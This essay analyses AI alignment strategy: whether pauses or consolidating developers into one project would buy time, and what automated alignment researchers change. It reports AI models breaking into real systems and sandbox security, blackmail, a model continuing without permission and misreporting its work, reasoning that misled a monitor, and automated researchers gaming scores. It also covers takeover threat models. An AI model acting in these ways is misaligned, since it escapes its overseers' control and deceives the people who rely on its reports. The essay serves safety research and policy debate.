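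Anthropic also came to understand the break-ins better with a few more weeks of work. On 30 July, in a hurry to disclose the incidents, it said they were closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. After rerunning the models and examining their internal activity, it withdrew that claim and concluded that the models were misaligned. The later analysis depended partly on earlier results, so it is a modest example of serial time helping research.

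OpenAI's best result is harder to credit to a pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models extremely hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of trials, and the new GPT-6 Astra in none. In a second test, an automatic reviewer refused one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

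OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running lines of work, including changes in pretraining and more careful grading during reinforcement learning, so two weeks in August can't account for much of it. OpenAI also modelled the first test on an incident it already knew about, and Anthropic's experience with blackmail shows that a model can do well on a familiar test and still misbehave elsewhere.

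In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). But it was more likely than its predecessor to continue without permission, use outside tools unsafely and misreport what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

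The tests caught these faults before release and OpenAI acted on them, which is how iteration should work. The case also shows that alignment gains don't automatically carry over to the next model, even a closely related one. Training that makes a model more persistent can undo training that keeps it within bounds, so developers may have to repeat much of the alignment work for each model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the root cause and continue with the same base model, using reinforcement learning to reward better conduct. By late November, OpenAI had not said whether it had found the cause.

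By 18 November OpenAI was presenting sandboxes and close monitoring as part of its normal process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out containment for models in research, alignment tests and monitoring for models its staff use, and protection against misuse and misalignment for models it releases. Neither company reports having used a pause for conceptual work. The pauses are therefore evidence of how much extra weeks help engineers and experimenters, but they don't test Soares's claim that theorists need decades.

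### Whether rivals had different ideas

Leike found that GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5. This would be stronger evidence that variety of ideas matters if OpenAI and Anthropic had used different methods, but their methods were mostly the same.

Training with human feedback is the oldest of these. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Leike and Amodei, introduced it for modern AI systems in a 2017 paper. Leike and Amodei now work at Anthropic, where most of the alignment training for Claude 4 was still of this kind. They brought the method with them, along with the weakness that showed up as blackmail.

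The use of written principles spread from Anthropic to OpenAI. In 2022, Anthropic described how an AI system could judge a model's answers against a list of principles, which it called a constitution. OpenAI published its own document, the Model Spec, in 2024. Pachocki now says that having AI grade a model's conduct against a "spec" or "constitution" is a core part of how companies make assistants. He also mentions shaping a model's character through the text it learns from, which Anthropic does by training Claude on its constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems.

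OpenAI and Anthropic also both rely on reading their models' reasoning, and both try not to train that reasoning directly. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable at OpenAI, and at Anthropic the reasoning of Mythos 5 misled a monitor. This is a clear example of correlated approaches, because having a second developer use the same check gave little protection against its failure.

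The companies also responded to the summer's incidents in similar ways. Fortune (2026) reports that both partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments, and that Anthropic built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's. Their public positions on slowing down differed more. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. But by the end of that month, Anthropic had disclosed that it too had paused some training.

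This similarity may mean that both companies found the methods that work. It may equally reflect staff moving between them, published papers, and models built in much the same way. Outsiders can't settle this from the published record, because they mostly see the methods that companies choose to describe.

Having two developers still helped in a way that has little to do with new methods. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that its models had also been breaking into real systems. Anthropic then used the details OpenAI had published to build new tests for Claude. It could learn from OpenAI's failure only because OpenAI had made it public.

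## What automated alignment researchers change

Estimates of how long alignment will take depend heavily on who does the work. Kokotajlo's estimate, for example, falls from more than a decade to a few years if trustworthy AI systems do most of the research. Automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do alignment research largely by themselves, could give the field a great deal of labour and much faster thinking, but perhaps not many independent ideas.

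### Leike's plan

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned well enough that they trust it to do the research better than they would. That model can then work on stronger systems. Leike thinks this is much easier than aligning superintelligence directly, because people can read and understand the work of a researcher of about their own ability. And if people are capable of solving the whole problem, a model that matches them should be able to solve it too.

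Carlsmith calls such a model an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that customers can use. He points out that an aligned superintelligence could also do alignment research, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Even with an alignment MVP, the plan could fail because research at the level of the best people might not be enough, however much of it there was, or because developers might not give the model enough time and computing power. Using an alignment MVP doesn't require a handoff like the one in the AI 2040 roadmap, since people can keep checking its work.

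Leike thinks this model is close. During 2025, Claude took over the auditing, nearly all the coding, and most of the reading of test records for his team's research. In an informal poll late that year, managers of alignment research said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager who would give up a quarter of a team presumably thinks the tools raise everyone else's output by at least a third, which is useful but far less than a tenfold gain.

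### Ten known faults

Anthropic has tested automated researchers on problems where a score shows which method works better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weak supervisor's answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap. The copies recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when the team applied one of the copies' best ideas to Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

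*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that corrects faults such as flattery and political bias with little human help. The largest test so far, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten faults that other researchers had already built tests for.

| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
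| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with a user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
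| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each fault, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, a copy chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests of the fault, and the copies shared their results on a forum.

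The rules were meant to exclude false gains. Another copy of Claude read the code in advance and rejected any method that used test data or borrowed answers from a stronger model. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. For every fault, the best method also improved results on a test the copies had never seen. The methods the team selected kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

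To compare these methods with human ideas, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored the same way. The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

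Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities, and a second attempt might have changed that. Claude's figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

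Claude's lead over people depends on which human result is used. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. In its summary, Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI systems search for promising methods, and then people refine those methods. They first called the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later dropped "Reliably" from the title and limited its claim to faults that researchers have already characterized well.

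Another of their trials comes closer to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the same kind of audit score that the team reported. The team also did not test whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning.

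### The time that remains

Automated researchers could shorten the chains of thought that set the pace in Soares's model. Suppose a problem needs L years of thinking in sequence and E years of experiments, and AI systems think k times as fast as people. The time it takes is then

T = L/k + E

If a problem takes five years of thinking and one year of experiments, making the thinking ten times faster cuts the total from six years to a year and a half. Experiments then take up two-thirds of the time instead of a sixth. Doubling the speed of thinking again would save only three months, while halving the time for experiments would save six.

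Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each experiment took half an hour. They expect some worse faults to appear only when a model works by itself for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments will fail, so that researchers run only the promising ones.

People also need time to understand the results. When people do the research, they check much of it as they go, but they have to study an AI system's work before they can rely on it. If that takes C years, the time becomes L/k + E + C. The figures in the table are examples, not estimates.

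| Problem | Years for people alone | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years of thinking, 1 of experiments | 6 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1 |
| The same, plus 1 year of checking | 6 | 2.5 | 2.05 | 2 |
| 2 years of thinking, 4 of experiments | 6 | 4.2 | 4.02 | 4 |
| 25 years of thinking, 2 of checking | 25 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2 |

Wen and colleagues report that they could understand and verify their automated researchers' ideas in far less time than it would have taken to come up with them. They expect this to get harder if developers reward AI systems only for results. Carlsmith suggests that people could let the research continue while they check it, and step in only when they find a problem. Checking then doesn't delay the research as long as the work is sound. But if people find a mistake three months late, they may lose three months of research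 that depended on it.

If the speed-up is real, each month of lead time becomes more valuable. Six months is a twelfth of the time needed for a problem that takes six years, but a third of the time for one that takes 18 months. This supports Larsen and Greenblatt's advice to save a short lead for when AI systems can do most of the work. Carlsmith also thinks extra time would remain extremely valuable after automation, because rushing the research while AI abilities grow explosively would be very dangerous.

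The same speed-up would help people making AI more capable. Suppose alignment needs five years of thinking and one of experiments, while dangerous AI needs seven and a half years of thinking and half a year of experiments. Without AI help, alignment is ready after six years, two years before dangerous AI. If everyone thinks ten times as fast but experiments take as long as before, alignment takes 18 months and dangerous AI takes 15, so alignment comes three months too late.

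If dangerous AI instead needed a full year of experiments, it would take 21 months and alignment would be ready in time. The outcome depends on which kind of research has to wait longer for its experiments. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research does, because capabilities researchers usually get clear feedback more easily. But capabilities researchers need very large training runs, which also take months.

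### What people can check

How long checking takes depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith calls research with a clear numerical score "number-go-up". Most work on the ten faults is of this kind. He distinguishes it from more ordinary science, where experts have to interpret experiments. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of reaching agreement on it over time. Conceptual research is the hardest to judge, and people disagree even about which existing alignment research is good.

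Scores need some checking because automated researchers sometimes cheat. Some of Wen and colleagues' automated researchers worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, which no one on the team had foreseen. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods they monitored. Most of it was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

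Carlsmith would therefore automate the testable work first. Large numbers of automated researchers could then run experiments on how people can best judge arguments that experiments can't settle. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major advances that can't be tested. He counts Einstein's relativity as testable because it made predictions, and thinks a lot of the theory that alignment needs may be testable in a similar way. But someone must still judge from all the evidence whether a model is safe, and he regards that judgement as partly conceptual.

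This matters most for Soares's long pieces of theory. Faster thinking would shorten them more than any other work, as the last row of the table shows, but they are also the hardest to check. If people needed ten years to agree that a theory was right, a tenfold speed-up would turn 25 years into twelve and a half, and even faster AI systems could save at most another two and a half.

People might also accept a wrong answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train the systems on human approval, which tends to remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they don't. Some mistakes would also be unlike human ones. For example, an AI system might name the file for a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.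 Reviewers would have more research to read and might feel pressed to read it quickly.

In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on later correction, because a company could deploy a model wrongly judged safe before anyone finds the mistake. As a partial remedy, they suggest having AI systems condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies that people have time to check.

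### Many copies of one judgement

Copies of the same model have the same weights, so they probably share many errors of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all find the next model safe but rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Readers who treat the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident.

Suppose ten papers each report a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. Someone who thinks a model is 50% likely to be scheming then sees it pass all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all the tests is wrong, and that any model would pass them, the chance of scheming is still about 9%. Passing the tests from ninety more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

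A reader made a similar argument in reply to *Alignment is not solved*. The reader argued that people can trust human science because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field staffed by copies of one model would lose that protection. Reviewers would need to check more than the difficult judgements, because an AI system that writes research code makes dozens of small decisions, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention, and any of them could contain an error that all the copies share.

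Leike suggested letting models try many ideas, even poor ones, and repeating the most interesting results many times. Repetition works well against random errors. If each of five copies of a model has an independent 20% chance of missing a flaw, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times. But repetition doesn't help with a flaw the model never notices, because every copy will miss it.

In the experiments, copies easily converged on the same ideas. When Wen and colleagues let their nine copies choose freely, most soon settled on a few directions. Copies that began with different directions explored more widely and reached better results in less time. Chen and colleagues found even stronger convergence. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own honest answers, and 95% of those for power seeking trained it to prefer some answers over others. Both techniques came from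 earlier research.

Convergence did little harm in that experiment. Copies with a wider range of ideas did no better, and giving five copies different human ideas to start from didn't help either. Published research already contained good methods for these faults, so the copies mostly had to refine those methods. Variety may have helped in Wen and colleagues' work because the published methods worked poorly on the problem they started from.

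A developer can also ask for variety. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the results on one audit were much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Without that rule, the judge had rated Claude's winning methods for these two faults about as novel as the human ideas, which suggests that human researchers also follow the literature. Such instructions change what the copies try, but they may not change how the copies decide whether something worked.

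Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, propose using teams of different AI models for scientific research in general. Drawing partly on Zollman's work, they argue that a varied team will keep pursuing a neglected hypothesis for longer. Their example is stomach ulcers, which most researchers came to blame on excess acid. The idea that bacteria were responsible survived only because a few people kept working on it.

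Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to vary a team. Developers can add randomness to a model's answers, give copies of it different roles, or use models with different training data and designs. The authors think roles can provide much of the benefit with a single model. But they warn that a model asked to criticise itself will usually have the same gaps in its knowledge, and a copy playing the critic seems likely to have them too. Using different models therefore looks like the best way to catch shared errors.

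Singer and Garzino Demo support their case with argument rather than an experiment, and the simulations behind it are sensitive to their settings, as Rosenstock and colleagues found with Zollman's. Singer and Garzino Demo expect models with different designs to make different mistakes but don't measure how often they do. The leading companies build their models in much the same way, so models from two of them may share more errors than one would expect from separate companies.

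### One model family or several

A project that uses one family of models for all its alignment research is therefore more exposed to a shared error than a field that uses several. In the example of the ten papers, suppose a second family of models writes ten more, and its theory also has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two theories' errors are independent and the tested model passes all twenty tests, the chance that it is scheming falls from about 9% to 1%. If the second theory is wrong in half the cases where the first is, the chance falls only to about 5%.

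A single project could get this protection by training a second family of models with different data and methods. It would have to use some of its computing power on a model that might never become a product, and its managers could be tempted to cut that work. But a project that combined the resources of several companies could spare the computing power more easily than any one of them.

Several projects already have different models, but they benefit from this variety only if they use the models to check one another's work. If five companies each rely on their own models and each accepts a 9% risk, none of them is safer than a single project would be, and every extra system in use adds another chance of a dangerous failure, as in Zenil's ecosystem. To check one another's work, companies would have to share unpublished research or let outsiders examine it with other models, but they often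 treat such research as a commercial secret.

Using different models leaves some shared errors in place. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers can have the same biases, and that research projects can share methods and assumptions whichever AI system does the work.

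## Whether one project would supply time and several would supply ideas

Several companies can check one another's models, but rivalry also gives each of them a reason to hurry. People who favour consolidation hope to remove that reason. In Forethought's analysis of a single Western AGI project, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine how much difference consolidation would make. They use "Western" largely to mean American, and "centralisation" to mean that only one project does pretraining, whether the government merges the existing projects or shuts down all but the leader.

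### How much time a single Western project would add

A merger would end the race between American companies, but Davidson and Hadshar suspect that this would save less time than it seems. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow companies down without merging them. Competition also helps safety, because companies look for faults in their rivals' systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. If customers want safer products and can recognise them, companies have a reason to build them.

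The intensity of the race with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. Faster American progress could therefore make the race less intense, because a developer that is far ahead has time to stop when its models become dangerous. Pooling the computing power of all the American companies might produce such a lead. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas might also slow a single American project.

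Suppose the leading American company would reach a dangerous level of ability in 36 months, a second American company in 38 and China in 42. Suppose also that pooling computing power cuts the remaining time by a quarter, and that China also cuts its time by a quarter if it reacts.

| Situation | First American developer (months) | China (months) | Lead the first developer can spend (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
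| American companies race each other | 36 | 42 | 2 |
| American companies slow down together | 36 | 42 | 6 |
| One project, and China doesn't react | 27 | 42 | 15 |
| One project, and China reacts | 27 | 31.5 | 4.5 |
| One project gains no speed, and China reacts | 36 | 31.5 | None, because China is first |

If China doesn't react, the merger makes the usable lead much longer by moving nine months from the period before dangerous models exist to the period after, but China still arrives in month 42. That suits Larsen and Greenblatt, who want to study those models during a pause, but it gives no extra time to theorists who don't need them. If China does react, the single project has two and a half months more than a company in a race would have, but less than companies that slow down together would have. China also arrives ten and a half months sooner.

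So the value of a merger depends on the alternative. Davidson and Hadshar compare it with regulated companies and expect little gain. Someone who thinks regulation will fail would compare it with the first row of the table and expect a larger gain. Davidson and Hadshar list the failure of regulation as one way they could be wrong, and President Trump's rejection of Amodei's proposed slowdown makes that failure more plausible.

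A lead also provides time only if the project uses it to pause. If a government creates the project to beat China, its leaders may find it politically harder to stop, even with a larger lead. In the example, a project with a 15-month lead but only a one-in-five chance of pausing would provide three months on average, half the six months the companies would provide if they kept an agreement to use their whole lead. However, Hadshar accepted a reader's point that it could be much easier to stop one project than many at once.

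Theft could remove the lead altogether. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. But attacks on it might be more serious and start earlier. It might also have more people who could leak its secrets, for example if three companies with 100 staff each became a project with 1,000.

Aaron Scher, who worked with Peter Barnett on the report about halting AI, thinks an attacker would be more likely to steal from at least one of several projects than from a single project. He supposes that an attacker has a 50% chance of success against one project. If there were three projects and dividing the attacker's effort cut the chance to 33% against each, the attacker would still have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one. The figures are invented, and he treats the three outcomes as independent. Hadshar expects that the government could protect two to five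 projects very strongly.

Davidson and Hadshar find it very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad, but their main reason is that it would concentrate power. A single project closely tied to the government could keep its best systems to itself, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if somebody had secretly made those systems loyal to one person or group.

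Their only claim about alignment is that centralisation wouldn't significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and accept that a large enough risk could outweigh their concern about power. People who think misalignment is much more likely therefore can't simply adopt their verdict. Hadshar replied that the case for one project would remain unclear even with a much higher estimate, because the race with China might get worse, and the race between Western companies might matter less since governments could regulate it.

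They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either structure matters more than the number of projects. A well-run single project and a well-regulated group of companies would both depend on a competent American government, so if either is achievable, the other may well be too.

### An international project with a short monopoly

A project that included several countries could have fewer rivals to stay ahead of. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively recommends such a project over a US government project, regulated private companies or a UN-led project. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The only founding members would be the United States and eight allies that share intelligence with it or supply equipment for making chips. They would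 agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

Other countries, including China, could join later. Non-members that didn't train frontier models would receive a share of the profits and access to some models, while those that did would lose all AI trade with members. These terms would give countries a reason not to race, whereas a purely American project might mainly encourage them to catch up.

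The plan would bring AGI closer, because the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to get decisively ahead. The writer would gladly accept an earlier AGI in return for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start it. This is the trade in the third row of the table, where a developer gives up time early on to gain time with capable models.

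The writer prefers late time because far more labour will go into safety once AI systems can do the research. The writer thinks that even imperfectly aligned systems could do this work if they were no more able than people, because developers could control them or pay them. A pause of a few months at that point could achieve a great deal. The argument depends on AI systems being useful researchers before they are fully trustworthy, which Larsen and Greenblatt also assume. MIRI, which rejects even a single project under tight controls, doesn't expect extra months to produce the missing theory.

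It isn't obvious that the project would pause when it should. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty lists major decisions such as which company builds the systems, what principles the systems follow and when to deploy them, but it doesn't list pausing a training run.

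The United States could therefore refuse a pause by itself, unless the project's safety policy already required one. Members would have to approve that policy by a two-thirds majority. The leaders of all founding countries would also have access to shutdown switches for the data centres. The switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but a worried member could presumably use them to force a halt. That would be a crude way to get time for research, since researchers need the data centres' computers too.

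The writer has become less confident in the plan and gives two reasons in a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version. A rapid acceleration driven by software alone now seems likelier to be modest, and companies may solve alignment because they have a financial incentive to. Either would reduce the value of the extra months a monopoly provides. But the plan's other purpose, preventing one country from controlling superintelligence, would remain.

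### Whether a failure or a success spreads further

Several projects might supply more ideas, but each might also do harm. In a comment on the Forethought analysis, Scher compares building an AGI to drawing from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, and he thinks one misaligned system could be catastrophic.

This danger is separate from racing, because even unhurried projects would build more systems, any of which could be misaligned. Scher wants a single, tightly controlled process that inspects every system and uses the aligned ones to improve alignment research before anyone builds another. He thinks the time between systems would make later ones more likely to be aligned.

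His argument rests on the claim that destroying is easier than defending. If one side tried to destroy humanity and another with similar resources tried to protect it, he expects the destroyers to win, because people die easily and are open to threats against their families. He also expects advanced AI to compress about a century of technological progress into five years, and thinks aligned systems would have to defend against every lethal invention. He thinks aligned AI would not help much if it arrived three months before misaligned AI. His historical examples, including mass shootings and the assassination of American presidents, show that attackers often succeed against particular people. They are weaker evidence about attacks on everyone at once, which he admits are pretty hard with current technology.

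Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She was not convinced that going from one project to two or three would be harmful. She worried more about a misaligned system without rivals than about one in a world that also contains powerful aligned systems.

Davidson went further, suggesting that one responsible laboratory may be enough to make the whole field safe. It might find a solution to alignment and share it. It might produce compelling evidence that ordinary training leads AI systems to seek power, which would make every developer take more care. Or it might show that safe development can be commercially viable, which would leave other companies no excuse. He thinks decisive evidence would be less likely to appear if the government picked one of the five leading laboratories at random and closed the others.

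A small model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each of n projects independently has a chance a of building an aligned system. If any misaligned system causes a catastrophe, the outcome is safe only if every project succeeds. If one success protects everybody, the outcome is safe unless every project fails. Let s be the chance that a success spreads in time, either because other developers adopt the method or because the aligned system can contain the others. The chance of a safe outcome is then

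s(1 − (1 − a)^n) + (1 − s)a^n

With one project, the chance is a. Several projects are safer than one only if a success is likely enough to spread, and the table gives the threshold.

| Chance that each project succeeds | Two projects | Three projects | Five projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 63% | 76% |

Two projects are safer than one if the chance that success spreads between them is above one half, however hard alignment is. With more than two projects, that threshold depends on the difficulty. If each project has a 90% chance of success, one will probably be enough, and extra ones mainly add chances of failure. If each has a 20% chance, a single project will probably fail, so extra attempts help more. The gain can still be small, since with five such projects and a 40% chance that success spreads, the chance of a safe outcome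 rises from 20% to 27%.

The table also assumes that each project is as careful as a single project would be. If competition lowered each project's chance of success from 50% to 40%, two projects would be safer than one only if success spread more than 71% of the time. If all projects used the same methods and always succeeded or failed together, their number wouldn't matter. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 that developers converge on methods therefore weakens Scher's argument as well as Davidson's.

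The rest of the exchange was mostly about s, though the participants didn't use that term. Scher guessed that a shared solution would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for decisive evidence and 20% for better safety practices. These estimates assume that each happens, which he doubted. Sharing a solution would mean giving valuable secrets to competitors, and he had seen companies publish little safety research that rivals could use in their products.

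He also thought that decisive evidence would lead either a government to stop the other developers, which he regards as a form of centralisation, or the leading companies to hold back voluntarily. He thought voluntary restraint might gain one to three years before other developers caught up. That is about the time available under Greenblatt's Plan B, so a discovery by one of several laboratories could itself provide time.

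Davidson answered that a company could use an aligned AGI without revealing how it was aligned. The system could help establish whether other companies' models were aligned, or the company could prove that its own was and win customers. Scher expected customers to care only a little, as they do about companies' environmental records, and thought fewer than 500 people could follow the proof. Davidson replied that customers benefit directly from an AI system that doesn't work against them, and that most people would rely on a regulator's judgement.

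Later events supported Scher on customers. A 2025 comment pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that people complained but kept using them. One defender of having several projects agreed, but doubted that an ordinary government project would behave much better. This commenter still thought two projects were probably better than one, and probably also better than six.

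The record on sharing is more favourable to Davidson. Anthropic has since published how it fixed the blackmail fault, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to find similar incidents of its own. But those incidents also fit Scher's argument, because two developers produced dangerous failures and a single developer might have produced fewer. None was a catastrophe, so others had time to learn from them.

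Davidson expects that, now and for the next few years, one success will do more good than one failure does harm. Once AI systems can design weapons that threaten the whole world, he thinks a single failure could matter more. This is a reason to have several projects now and perhaps fewer later. A government that followed this plan would have to consolidate the companies just when they had become most powerful.

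### When the number of projects and the variety of ideas come apart

One reader of the Forethought analysis thought a single project would slow AI down, and gave nuclear fusion as an example. In this reader's account, many groups were trying different designs in the 1960s and learning quickly. Then supporters of the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds very hot gas in place with magnets, won the competition for government money for about half a century. Progress became very slow, and nobody explored designs that might have been far better.

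Another reader thought the effect ran the other way, because fusion was so hard that the field had to concentrate on a few expensive machines, and today's start-ups depend on better magnets and materials that didn't exist before. We can't tell from one field's history which account is right. If the first is right, consolidation would add time by reducing the variety of capabilities research. But it would probably also reduce the variety of alignment research under the same managers, so the field would gain time and lose variety when it may lack either.

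One organisation can also support rival methods, as the American atomic bomb project did. Its officials had a large budget, an urgent deadline and no confidence in any single method, and they could measure how much material each one produced. The managers of an AI project might be less willing to support alternatives if they believed in the current way of training models and had no equally clear measure of success.

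Variety depends less on the number of projects than on how many people can independently decide to fund a line of research. A single project could divide its alignment budget among teams that chose their own methods and could continue without the main team's approval. Forethought's proposal for an international project would let the project hire more than one company, which could preserve several research cultures. But a project under pressure could cut the teams doing unusual research first. With separate companies, no single manager could cancel all the unusual research.

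Having separate companies doesn't guarantee a variety of ideas. A company that thinks it is in a race has a strong reason to copy the method that already works for its rivals, since an untried one could delay it by months. Merging five companies that used nearly the same methods would lose few ideas, though it would remove the chance that one of them later takes a different direction.

Researchers outside the companies may lose more. Competing companies sell access to their models because they need the revenue and fear losing customers. Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to have much less reason to offer its best systems to others. They raise this as a problem of power, but it could also affect research, because many university researchers and small institutes study models they can't afford to build. If the project kept its best models to itself, the field could lose these researchers'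 independent approaches.

### Designs that combine one project with several

Some proposals separate the work that developers race to do from the work that benefits from variety. Forethought's analysis suggests a central project that does only pretraining and safety testing, and must share models close to its best with private companies. A comment under the analysis adds that more than five companies would adapt the models, build products and sell access to them, and check the safety of each use. It also proposes barring the central project from selling services or lobbying with the profits.

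Such a project would end the Western race to pretrain larger models. It would also leave room for different ideas, because much of today's alignment work happens after pretraining. Anthropic, for instance, corrected the blackmail mainly by changing later training. If five companies started from the same model, researchers could compare each company's methods fairly, since differences in the results would come from the later training.

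However, all five companies would inherit any fault that came from pretraining. They could also still race dangerously under a rule that covered only pretraining, because long reinforcement learning has made models more capable and more willing to act beyond their limits. And the central project would train the AI systems that do AI research. The alignment of those systems may matter most, and the companies would contribute little variety there.

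Another reader preferred a proposal, credited to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which one coalition would develop several AGI systems together, for instance by training them at the same time on separate groups of computers. A common schedule could give every team the same pause. Scher's concern about extra draws would still apply, but the coalition could hold back all the systems until it had inspected each one. Whether the teams had different ideas would depend on how much freedom the coalition gave them.

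A government could instead leave the companies separate and require them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Davidson and Hadshar count this as a form of pluralism because several companies still do the pretraining. Scher thinks such strict regulation is centralisation in practice because one authority decides who may train what and when. They therefore disagree partly about what to call this arrangement. Both sides could support a common limit on several developers, though Scher expects ordinary regulation to go badly and Davidson and Hadshar are more hopeful.

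AI 2040's Plan A applies the common limit across borders and requires developers to publish their AI research. Developers would have less need for secrecy under such a limit, because no one could use a discovery to race ahead. With the research public, companies could check one another's work, which secrecy now prevents, and researchers everywhere could check a company's claims about its models, including claims that a pause had made them safer.

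Openness could reduce variety if everyone saw the same early results and moved to the same approach. In simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, though, that risk was small in large groups.

A more serious drawback is that published research also helps people make AI more capable. Under the agreement, the limit would prevent them from using all of it. If the agreement broke down, every developer would start from the same high level, and the most cautious would have no lead to give them time for safety work. A country that had hidden chips from inspectors could also use the published methods to train a dangerous model with fewer chips.

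Some alignment research also depends on secrecy. Developers need tests that a model hasn't seen, but a future model may learn about any published test from its training text. Developers could publish a test only after retiring it, or let outside evaluators use it without releasing it. Either way, they would need an exception to full openness for the tests they use to judge whether a pause has worked.
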